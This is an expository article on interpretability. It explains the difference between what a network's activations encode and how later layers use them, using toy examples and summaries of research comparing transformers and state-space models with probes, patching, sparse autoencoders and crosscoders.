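# Encoding and use in neural networks: when the same internal representation is read out differently

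## Encoding, readout and causal use

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of internal states. These states usually carry more information about the input than any one output depends on, so researchers who study the internals of trained networks distinguish between finding that a state contains a piece of information and finding that the rest of the network uses it. The same information can be present in two networks and push their outputs in opposite directions.

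The smallest example has two networks with one hidden unit each (a hidden unit is a number computed between input and output). Both networks take readings from sensors in a room, and in both the hidden unit *h* is the room's temperature in °C minus 20. The first network controls a fan and the second controls a heater. Each network outputs the change in power to its device, which is +1 × *h* for the fan and −1 × *h* for the heater, so a warmer room means more power to the fan and less to the heater.

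Someone who looks only at the hidden units cannot tell these two networks apart, because adding 20 to *h* gives the exact room temperature in both. But raising *h* by 3 without changing the sensors gives the fan three more units of power and the heater three fewer. A third network, which controls the lights, also computes *h* but has an output weight of 0. Adding 20 to *h* still gives the exact temperature there, but changing *h* has no effect on the lights.

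### Layers, activations and the cut

Real networks have the same arrangement on a larger scale. A network is a stack of layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾, the list computed by layer *l* as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last list as the output. The numbers between the input and the output are the network's activations.

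A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the *d* numbers, and this sum measures how far an activation lies along that direction. The fan network has essentially only one direction. In large networks, directions tend to be more informative than single units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks encode more properties than they have dimensions by giving the properties nearly perpendicular directions that share units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an unproven hypothesis. The survey also treats the idea that each property has its own straight direction as an approximation. It works in many settings, but some properties lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting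 subspaces.

Sometimes a single neuron is enough to read out a property of the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) discuss a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best systems of the time at predicting whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues describe such a case by splitting the network at the layer of interest into f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ turns the review's text into activations and f₂ turns the activations into a guess at the next character. The neuron tracks sentiment because of f₁, but whether the guess depends on the neuron is a fact about f₂ and is much less settled. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, and they judge its results unclear.

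A network can be split in the same way at any layer, with the layers before the cut encoding the input and the layers after it reading out the result. In the preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) measures the two parts separately, testing how a controlled change to the input alters the activations at the cut and how sensitive a chosen output is to each of those activations.

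The cut has to cross every path from input to output, or the activations at the cut will account for only part of the effect. The encoding and readout are also less independent in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier computes the same upstream activations whichever two classes a researcher later compares. In a language model, the question is part of the input text, so a new question can change the encoding as well as the readout. A researcher who wants to attribute a change to the readout alone therefore has to check that the encoding stayed the same.

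### Transformers and state-space models

Two designs of language model come up repeatedly in comparisons of this kind, and they differ mainly in how they carry earlier text forward.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Part of each layer processes each token separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes a query and compares it with the keys of that token and every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and uses these to average the tokens' values. The residual stream at one layer, taken across all tokens, is therefore a complete cut in Shu's sense. The output of a single attention head (one of several parallel attention computations) is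 not a complete cut, because the rest of the stream reaches later layers without passing through it.

A state-space model replaces this archive with a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) writes the update for Mamba, the best-known family, as sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and the output as oₜ = Cₜᵀsₜ. Here xₜ is the current input, Aₜ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ what it writes into the state, and Cₜ what it reads from it. The first Mamba made all three operations depend on the current input. Because Cₜ varies with the input, the same stored state can give different outputs at different moments. Mamba-2 related the recurrence to a structured form of attention, and Mamba-3 added complex-valued dynamics, among other changes.

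*Priming* (2026) contrasts attention's "eidetic" memory, which retains every token's representation exactly, with the "fading" memory of a state that must compress the whole history. For models of 1.5 billion parameters, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) gives a transformer's store as 0.60 GB at roughly 3,000 tokens and 25.77 GB at roughly 128,000, while the state of a 24-layer Mamba-2 model stays at 26 MB. Some models mix the two designs. Jamba, an example in *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging for Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Inference* (2026), has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

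A transformer can thus leave a detail where it first occurred and retrieve it later, whereas a Mamba layer loses any detail it does not write into its state. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) takes this bottleneck as a reason to ask whether the two designs learn different representations. Even if they learn the same ones, they retrieve information through different mechanisms.

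### Tools on either side of the cut

A linear probe is a simple model, separate from the network, that a researcher trains to predict a property from the network's activations. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and turns the result into a guess. The researcher adjusts the weights using examples with known answers. A probe for temperature would get the same perfect score on the fan, the heater and the lights.

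An ablation removes part of a representation, for instance by setting a unit to zero or to its average value, or by subtracting the activation's component along one direction. In a room at 25 °C, setting *h* to zero lowers the fan's power by five units and raises the heater's by five. A researcher who measured only how much worse each device performed might well get the same result for both, so they also need to record whether each device's power rose or fell.

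Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations recorded on another input. Suppose a researcher records *h* = −5 in a room at 15 °C and copies that value into a run at 25 °C, where *h* was +5. The fan's output falls by ten and the heater's rises by ten, although the sensors still read 25 °C.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, scaled to set the strength. Raising *h* by 3 was an example. In chat models, a common way to find the direction is to average the activations on each of two sets of prompts and take the difference between the averages. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which the model refuses one set of prompts but not the other, and intervening along the difference can strongly raise or lower the refusal rate.

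A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers use it when they do not know in advance which properties to look for. It trains on activations from one place in the network, with a penalty for using many features at once. It gets no information about what happens downstream, so it cannot distinguish between different uses of the same activation. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it extracts may have no causal role in the original network.

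### Five terms and what separates them

A representation is internal activity that varies systematically with a property of the input, and encoding is the relation between the two. In Radford's network, the representation is the value of one neuron, and the encoding is the way this value rises with praise and falls with complaint. If the directions were reversed, the value would carry just as much information.

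Decodability is the degree to which an outside observer can recover the property, and it depends on the observer as well as on the network. A powerful enough decoder could work out from a person's retina which objects are in view, since the later stages of the brain do so using only the retina's output, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) apply the idea to machine learning in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. Because of this problem, many researchers use only linear probes, reasoning that the next layer could easily extract whatever a linear probe can. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable proxy in many cases, but they point out that most steps from layer to layer in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe can misrepresent what the next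 layer is able to use.

Readout is the computation by which the later part of a network turns internal activity into output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of a readout that loses information only at the last step, when the model picks the higher-scoring of two candidate answers. Suppose the first candidate always scores 10, and the second scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model always picks the first candidate, even though anyone could tell the right answer from the second score.

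A network causally uses an encoded property if changing that property inside the network, while holding everything else fixed, would change the output. In the two-candidate example, changing the property would change the second score but not the model's choice, so anyone who claims that the network uses the property has to say which output they mean.

A claim about causal use also needs a different kind of evidence from a claim about decodability. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, on which association is the lowest rung and intervention the next. If a layer's activations predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer might play no part in refusing, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, the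 layer has an effect under the conditions of the test, though this does not make it *the* mechanism of refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found and then measured the model's behaviour. They found that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

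*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two versions of the gap between encoding and causal use in models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single axis is informative in every layer from 0 to 15, with perfect accuracy at layer 5, where intervening along the axis also has its largest effect. The probe's success narrows the search to a range of layers but does not single out layer 5. In the understanding component of a second model, BAGEL, a probe succeeds only in certain layers, and intervening along the single axis has no effect. This is a dissociation, meaning that information is encoded but the intervention does not show that the model uses it. The model may still use the same information along another direction.

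A deployment regime is the sign, strength, conditions and target of a network's causal use of a representation. The fan and the heater differ in sign. A fan with an output weight of +2 would differ from the first fan in strength, and one that responds to *h* only at night would differ in conditions. The target is the output being considered. Researchers express sign and strength together as a signed effect, which is how much, and in which direction, a given change in the representation moves a chosen output. Shu reports a case where a difference in conditions also changed the sign. In the language model Qwen2.5, changing how the prompt presented the problem reversed the average effect of an edit, while the weights, the edit and the two possible answer words stayed the same.

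"Deployment regime" is not a standard term. Researchers mostly use the terms "readout", "use" or "encoding versus use". By a "deployed" model they mean one that someone has released to users, which is unrelated to the sense above.

The fan and the heater are easy to compare because somebody built them to match. Comparing trained networks is harder for three reasons. First, their units differ in number and order, so they have no shared *h*. To tell whether they have the same representation, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that translates the activity of one network into that of the other. Second, comparing signs to tell whether the networks use the representation differently requires outputs that mean the same thing in both. If an engineer relabelled the heater's output as "power saved", its sign would flip without any change to the encoding. Third, the evidence must establish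 both that the representation is the same and that its use differs. A probe bears only on the first, and an intervention in one network does not show that the other has a matching representation. There does not seem to be a clear published case of two separately trained architectures that put a matched representation to opposite use. The reported cases meet only some of these requirements.

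## When two networks hold the same representation

People who compare networks use "the same representation" to mean anything from identical activations to a loose statistical resemblance. How much one can conclude from a difference in readout depends on which of these they have shown.

### Grades of sameness

The strictest case is a single frozen encoder with two output heads. A researcher trains a network, freezes its weights up to some layer, and trains two separate readouts on that layer's activations. Both systems have the same f₁ and differ only in f₂, so comparing them requires no alignment map. Because the researcher imposed the match, this setup cannot show whether two separately trained networks would learn the same encoding and then use it differently.

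Separately trained networks may instead match up to a rotation. To check this, a researcher runs both on the same inputs, puts the activations in two matrices A and B with one row per input, subtracts each column's mean, and finds the orthogonal matrix R that brings AR as close as possible to B. (An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, and may also mirror it, but preserves lengths and angles.) This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the fit is perfect, the distance between the activations for any two inputs is the same in both networks. High-variance directions dominate the fit, so it can look excellent even when a property that accounts for little of the variance has no match.

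A looser standard allows any linear map, h′ ≈ Mh, where M can also stretch and shear the space. Anything a linear probe can recover from Mh, another linear probe can recover from h. However, M can amplify a property that is faint in one network until it dominates in the other. M can also discard information, so a good fit from the first network to the second doesn't guarantee a good fit in the other direction. Researchers use such maps to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another (model stitching) and to move probes and steering vectors between networks.

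Similarity indices give a score instead of a map. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For two centred activation matrices X and Y, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when Y is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of X. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. It finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, computes the share that appear in both lists, and averages that share over inputs. With *k* = 10, a score of 0.4 means that the two lists have four neighbours in common on average. Neither index shows which direction in one network corresponds to a given direction in the other. Replacing Y with −Y leaves both scores unchanged, so they carry no information about sign.

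The loosest standard is shared dictionary features. A researcher trains sparse autoencoders and counts two features as the same if they fire on the same inputs. Two networks can share many features and differ in the rest, and the angles between the shared features may be quite different in each network. One advantage of this standard over an index is that it matches particular properties that a person can often name.

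### The sign and basis problem

Suppose a second fan has a hidden unit equal to 20 minus the room's temperature and an output weight of −1. In a room at 25 °C, the unit is −5, so the fan's power goes up by 5, as the first fan's does. Someone who compared only the output weights would group this fan with the heater.

In a network that uses the tanh function, any hidden unit's sign can be reversed without changing the network's output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If a unit computes h = tanh(u·x + b) and contributes wh to the next layer, reversing the signs of u, b and w changes its activation to −h, but its contribution is (−w)(−h), which is still wh. A layer of *n* such units therefore has 2ⁿ versions with identical behaviour. Two training runs can end in different versions, so two networks can represent the same information in opposite directions and still use it in the same way.

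The general case takes one line of algebra. Let the first network's output be y = wᵀh, and let the second network's states be h′ = Mh for some invertible M. If the second network computes the same output from its own states, its readout w′ must satisfy w′ᵀMh = wᵀh for every h. That requires Mᵀw′ = w, or

w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w = M⁻ᵀw.

The product is then unchanged: w′ᵀh′ = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = wᵀh. Setting M = −1 gives the sign flip. If M is a rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so states and readouts rotate in the same way. If M is not orthogonal, they change in different ways, and comparing weights becomes unreliable.

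Comparing the output weights on a hidden unit that two networks share can be misleading, because the networks can behave identically even when those weights differ. Suppose a network with two hidden units controls a fan. Let h₁ be the temperature minus 20 and h₂ the humidity minus 50, with output weights (1, 0), so that the fan responds only to temperature. A second fan's network has h₁ + h₂ in its first unit and h₂ in its second, with weights (1, −1). Its output is h₁ + h₂ − h₂ = h₁, so the two fans behave identically in every room, even though the humidity unit holds the same value in both networks and has a weight of 0 in the first and −1 in the second.

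Interventions on single units have the same problem. Setting the humidity unit to zero does nothing to the first fan but alters the second whenever the humidity isn't 50. These are different edits, so their different effects don't show a difference in use. Raising the second fan's humidity unit alone by one corresponds in the first fan to raising humidity by one and lowering temperature by one. A change v in the first network corresponds to Mv in the second, and the two changes have the same effect because w′ᵀMv = wᵀv.

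"Same encoding, opposite readout" therefore has a definite meaning only once M is fixed by something other than the output in question. One option is to use matched inputs, running both networks in the same rooms and fitting M to the pairs of states. Another is to use labelled concepts, finding the direction in each network along which activity rises with temperature and calling hotter positive in both. Either method gives M = −1 between the two one-unit fans, so their opposite weights amount to the same use. Between the fan and the heater, either method gives M = +1, so their opposite weights amount to opposite uses. If a researcher instead chose M to make the heater's output agree with the fan's, the result would be M = −1, which pairs a hot room in one network with a cold room in the other and removes the difference in use by construction.

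Matched inputs also determine M only along directions in which the inputs vary independently. If every damp room in the sample is also hot, many maps fit equally well, and some of them mix up humidity with temperature.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small open transformer, that started from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run did badly on the others. Its explained variance averaged between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. After a Procrustes rotation to align the runs, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, since their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99 and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00.

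Those recovered scores are weaker evidence than they look. In McCann's smaller test network, Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so a high score may show little more than a similar overall shape in two clouds of points. A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from under 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, a real improvement but still far from a full match. McCann also reports that separately trained dictionaries match well without rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.) He attributes this to decoders that agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But an autoencoder's encoder and decoder work in the same activation space, and it is hard to see how a random rotation could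 disturb only one of them.

McCann then added steering vectors from one Pythia run, unchanged, to the other runs and described the result as "inverted" transfer. His own summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, describes inverted transfer as steering in the opposite direction. On Pythia, though, he measured KL divergence, which is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities and is never negative. It was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other runs, but it can't show whether the steering reversed direction. A random rotation between runs wouldn't be expected to cause a reversal anyway. In 512 dimensions, a vector and its randomly rotated copy are almost perpendicular, with a cosine usually within 0.1 of zero, so the vector's effect in another run should be unrelated to its original effect.

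### Transformers and state-space models

Matching is harder across different architectures because even the kinds of units differ. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using sparse autoencoders to compare Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer state-space model that has the same tokenizer and training data. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most correlated activations.

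The average best correlation was 0.681. A maximum over so many candidates is high even by luck, so the comparisons matter more than the number itself:

| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
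| Features of a random autoencoder | below 0.196, with 99% probability |

Changing the architecture thus lowered the correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05. Individual neurons matched much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078. Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer *l* usually matched one near Mamba's layer 2*l*.

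The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that fire on a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can track the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, so a middling correlation could come from either a good match or a real difference. For this reason, they could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture. They also point out that autoencoders recover only some of a model's features, and that the missing features might be the ones that differ.

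*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features are "aligned" with those of Pythia-70m, a far more striking figure for a similar pair, but it deserves little weight. Features counted as aligned if their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does, reached 0.35. That threshold was chosen from the observed range of scores, which peaked at 0.41, with no random baseline. Two unrelated features that each fired on 55% of tokens would overlap at 0.38 by chance, which is enough to count as aligned.

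Feature matching ignores the overall layout of the representation space, which differs between architectures. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared transformers (Pythia and Falcon), state-space models (Mamba and FalconMamba) and the hybrid Jamba2, using about 500,000 token representations per model. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance, while the state-space models spread variance much more evenly. In Jamba2, the dominant direction grew after each attention layer and shrank over the following Mamba layers, which suggests that attention produces it.

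This difference in shape had little to do with where the models stored facts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to recover facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language, and restricted each probe to a small number of dimensions. The probes needed about the same number of dimensions for both architectures. Removing the directions with the most variance also hurt the probes about equally in both, so the transformers' dominant direction did not seem to hold more than its share of factual information.

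They then compared the two kinds of model directly. Since CKA is sensitive to a dominant direction, they first rescaled each space so that variance over a general corpus was equal in every direction. CKA was low over the general corpus and much higher within a single relation, such as occupation. Nearest-neighbour overlap, with *k* = 10 and 10,000 tokens, was also high between layers at similar depths. Pythia's neighbourhoods already resembled Mamba's after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, whereas its global geometry did not settle until roughly 25%. Rotations and uniform scaling leave the neighbour measure unchanged, but stretching one axis can change which points are neighbours. The measure is therefore not invariant to all global linear transformations, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it as invariant to them.

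Local and global measures of similarity also give different results for vision and language models. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow, whatever their architecture or type of data, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, identifies two distortions in the evidence. The similarity score that unrelated networks get by chance depends on their width, and searching more layers for the best-matching pair raises the score. After correcting for both, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence of global convergence, but local neighbourhoods still matched. Searching across layers could also inflate the scores reported by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who summarise CKA by its maximum across layers.

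*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the local/global reading. It argues that earlier work changed two things at once by comparing *which* items are close on a local scale with *how far apart* items are on a global scale. Tests of all four combinations showed convergence at both scales in which items are related, but much weaker agreement on distances. If the same holds for transformers and state-space models, which nobody seems to have tested, "global geometry diverges" would be too broad, because the divergence would be mainly in distances.

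Almost none of this evidence concerns how the networks use the representation. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz say that their methods do not establish a causal link to what the models generate. In their one intervention, they replaced a token's activation with a compressed copy and measured the KL divergence in the output. Both architectures degraded similarly, which suggests that they need a similar amount of information but not that they use it in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested use for a single behaviour, continuing a repeated sequence, and they patched components rather than the matched features.

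### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so it learns features that are already matched between them. Each feature has one activation fᵢ(x) but two decoder vectors, one per model. The reconstruction for model *m* is the sum of fᵢ(x)Wᵢᵐ over all features. Researchers call a feature shared if its two decoder vectors are about equally long, and exclusive to one model if the other model's decoder vector is close to zero.

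Whether a crosscoder labels a feature as shared or exclusive depends heavily on the training objective. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, two transformers from different developers. In the 500 most Llama-specific features of a standard crosscoder, Llama's decoder vector made up on average 89% of the two models' combined decoder vector length, so even these features still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction.

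Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model and sets the other model's decoder vectors there to exactly zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it generally found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. On the real models, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism.

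A reserved feature is exclusive to one model by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an independent check. They fitted a linear map between the two models and used it to translate each feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models with the feature and had a third model judge how similar the resulting behaviour was. Features from the reserved parts mostly got the top score for exclusivity, meaning that the behaviour differed. They take this as strong evidence that only one model has the feature, but the test does not rule out that both models have it and use it differently, or that the linear map translated it badly.

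*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) also reports the sign problem. The researchers trained two small five-layer models on the same billion tokens. One was dense, so every token passed through all of its parameters, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Their best crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Some of the shared features had decoder vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. In a standard crosscoder, many shared features had a cosine near 0, which Chaudhari and colleagues took as evidence that the standard crosscoder overstates how much the models share.

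But the two decoder vectors belong to different activation spaces, whose axes have not been aligned. If the models' states differ by a rotation, the decoder vectors for a perfectly shared feature can have any cosine, and in a high-dimensional space a random rotation will most likely give a value near 0. A cosine of −1 is no more informative about how the models use the feature than the −1 in the second fan. Testing whether they use it in opposite ways would require pushing each model along its own decoder vector and comparing the effects on the same output.

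### How flexible the map may be

So far the maps have been linear or stricter. Curved maps could also capture properties that don't lie along a straight direction, but a flexible enough map will match almost any two networks. If the first network gives each input in a list a different state, a lookup table from its states to the second network's states matches the two perfectly on those inputs, whatever either network has learned.

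Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and uses an alignment map to find the part of the network's state that is supposed to hold it. The researcher then replaces that part with the same part from another run and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The paper shows that with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state that would produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

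Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that even the last condition is unnecessary. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it has to name the recipient. The algorithm's inner variable is the order in which the names occur. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with *random* weights, which cannot do the task. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Orthogonal maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

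This matters for any claim about opposite use, because intervening on the network does not rule out that the map performs the computation itself. Researchers usually respond by limiting the map's complexity and reporting the limit with the result. Sutter and colleagues agree that some limit is necessary, but they see no principled way to set it. Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks encode the relevant properties linearly, which is part of what a researcher may want to find out. They observe that linear maps followed the model's actual learning more closely, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

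A researcher can take some precautions without settling that question. One is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and see how well it does. Another is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, where its accuracy was low. Testing it only on the first set would not have revealed this.

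How much a linear map restricts the fit depends on the data. In a space of 512 dimensions, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable numbers and a general linear map has 262,144. With fewer than 512 linearly independent inputs, a general linear map can fit any target, so a report should give the number of inputs along with the type of map.

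## How one representation can push an output in opposite directions

After fixing a map between two networks' hidden states, a researcher can compare how the networks use a property. Shu combines the separate measurements of encoding and readout into one signed number.

### The signed effect

Let δh be the change in the hidden state when the property changes by some amount, with one entry per unit. Let *m* be the output of interest and ℓ its gradient with respect to the hidden state, so that ℓₖ is the rate at which *m* rises when unit *k* rises and the other units stay where they are. The signed effect is the inner product of the two:

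τ = ℓ · δh = ℓ₁δh₁ + ℓ₂δh₂ + … + ℓ_dδh_d.

In the first fan network, one extra degree raises the hidden unit by 1 (δh = +1) and the output weight ℓ is +1, so the signed effect τ is +1. For the heater, τ = −1, and for the lights, τ = 0. In the second fan network, the hidden unit falls as the room warms, so δh = −1. The output weight is also −1, so the second fan has the same signed effect as the first, τ = +1.

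In a classifier or a language model, *m* is usually the difference between two scores, such as the score for "blue" minus the score for "red". The order of subtraction must be the same for both networks for their signs to be comparable.

### Small changes and large ones

A gradient is the slope at one point. If everything after the hidden state is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and τ is exact for an intervention of any size. If not, the Taylor expansion shows where the error comes from:

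m(h + δ) − m(h) = ℓ · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

Here δ is the change to the state, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Suppose *m* = *h* − *h*² and *h* starts at 0, where the slope is +1. Raising *h* by 0.1 raises *m* by 0.09, close to the 0.1 that the gradient predicts. But raising *h* by 2 lowers *m* by 2, although the gradient predicts a rise of 2.

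Researchers often approximate activation patching with gradients, a method called attribution patching, because a single backward pass gives estimates for all of a network's components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose checking each estimate with a reliability score, |½ δᵀHδ| / |ℓ · δ|. A score near 1 means that the curvature term left out of the estimate is about as large as the estimate itself, so the estimate's size and even its sign may be wrong. In the example above, the score is 0.1 for the small step and 2 for the large one.

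They compared the estimates with actual patching in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2, with a reliability score of 1.32, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from nonlinearities downstream of the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Looking at a neuron alone therefore will not show whether its gradient is trustworthy.

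A gradient can also be close to zero where a real intervention has a large effect. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed effects to attention. When a token already gives nearly all its attention to one other token, a small change to a query or key barely changes the attention weights, but a large change can move the attention elsewhere. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports errors in the other direction, with estimates that were about twice the effects of actual patching and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27).

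In Shu's tests on an image classifier, the local effect also matched the measured change more closely for smaller edits, with a rank correlation of 0.936 at half strength and 0.871 at full strength. Gradients are good for finding where to look, but a claim that two networks use a property with opposite signs should rest on real interventions at more than one strength.

### Two networks that differ only in their readout

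A two-unit model in Shu's supplement gives a case in which everything up to the readout is identical. Let *s* and *t* be two independent properties of the input, and let both networks compute

h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t.

Each unit mixes the two properties, but together they determine both exactly, since s = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and t = (h₁ − h₂)/2. The networks differ only in their output weights:

Network A: 0.75h₁ − 0.25h₂ = 0.5s + t

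Network B: 0.25h₁ − 0.75h₂ = −0.5s + t

When *s* = 2 and *t* = 1, both networks have the hidden state (3, 1), from which A outputs 2 and B outputs 0. Raising *s* to 4 changes the hidden state to (5, 3) in both, so A's output rises to 3 and B's falls to −1. The formula gives the same result. Each unit of *s* raises both hidden units by 1, so δh = (1, 1), and the signed effect per unit of *s* is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 in A and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 in B.

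The hidden states agree on every input, so any probe or similarity index gives the same score for both networks. A change of basis cannot explain the difference either, because the only linear map that fits these states is the identity.

Someone who compared only the signs of the output weights would conclude that the two networks work alike, because both have a positive weight on h₁ and a negative weight on h₂. Their outputs are also similar, with a correlation of 0.6 if *s* and *t* vary equally, because both networks use *t* in the same way.

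This is a better example than the fan and the heater because both networks use *t* in the same way. Relabelling the heater's output as "power saved" made it agree with the fan, but no relabelling of this kind makes A and B the same. Reversing the sign of B's output gives 0.5s − t, which agrees with A about *s* but now disagrees about *t*.

### Partial cancellation

In network A, the two units pull against each other. When *s* rises by 1, h₁ contributes +0.75 to the output and h₂ contributes −0.25. Shu measures this with an interference ratio, which is the squared net effect divided by the sum of the squared contributions:

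R = (c₁ + c₂ + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …).

For *s* in network A, this ratio is (0.75 − 0.25)² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. For *s* in network B, it is (0.25 − 0.75)² / 0.625, also 0.4. The contributions to *t* have the same sign, so the ratio for *t* is 1² / 0.625 = 1.6 in both networks. A ratio below 1 means that the contributions partly cancel, and a ratio above 1 means that they reinforce each other. If the contributions kept their sizes but had random signs, the ratio would average exactly 1. Squaring removes the sign of the net effect, so the ratio cannot distinguish A from B.

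The network still uses *s* at a ratio of 0.4, since each unit of *s* moves the output by half a unit. With weights w₁ and w₂, the effect of *s* is w₁ + w₂ and the effect of *t* is w₁ − w₂. Any readout that responds more strongly to *t* than to *s* must therefore give the two units weights of opposite sign, so the contributions of *s* through the two units at least partly cancel. This cancellation comes from the way the units mix the two properties. Multiplying all the weights by ten would make the effect of *s* ten times larger and leave the ratio at 0.4. The effect of *s* disappears only when the cancellation is complete, as in a network C that outputs 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ = t, where the ratio for *s* is 0.

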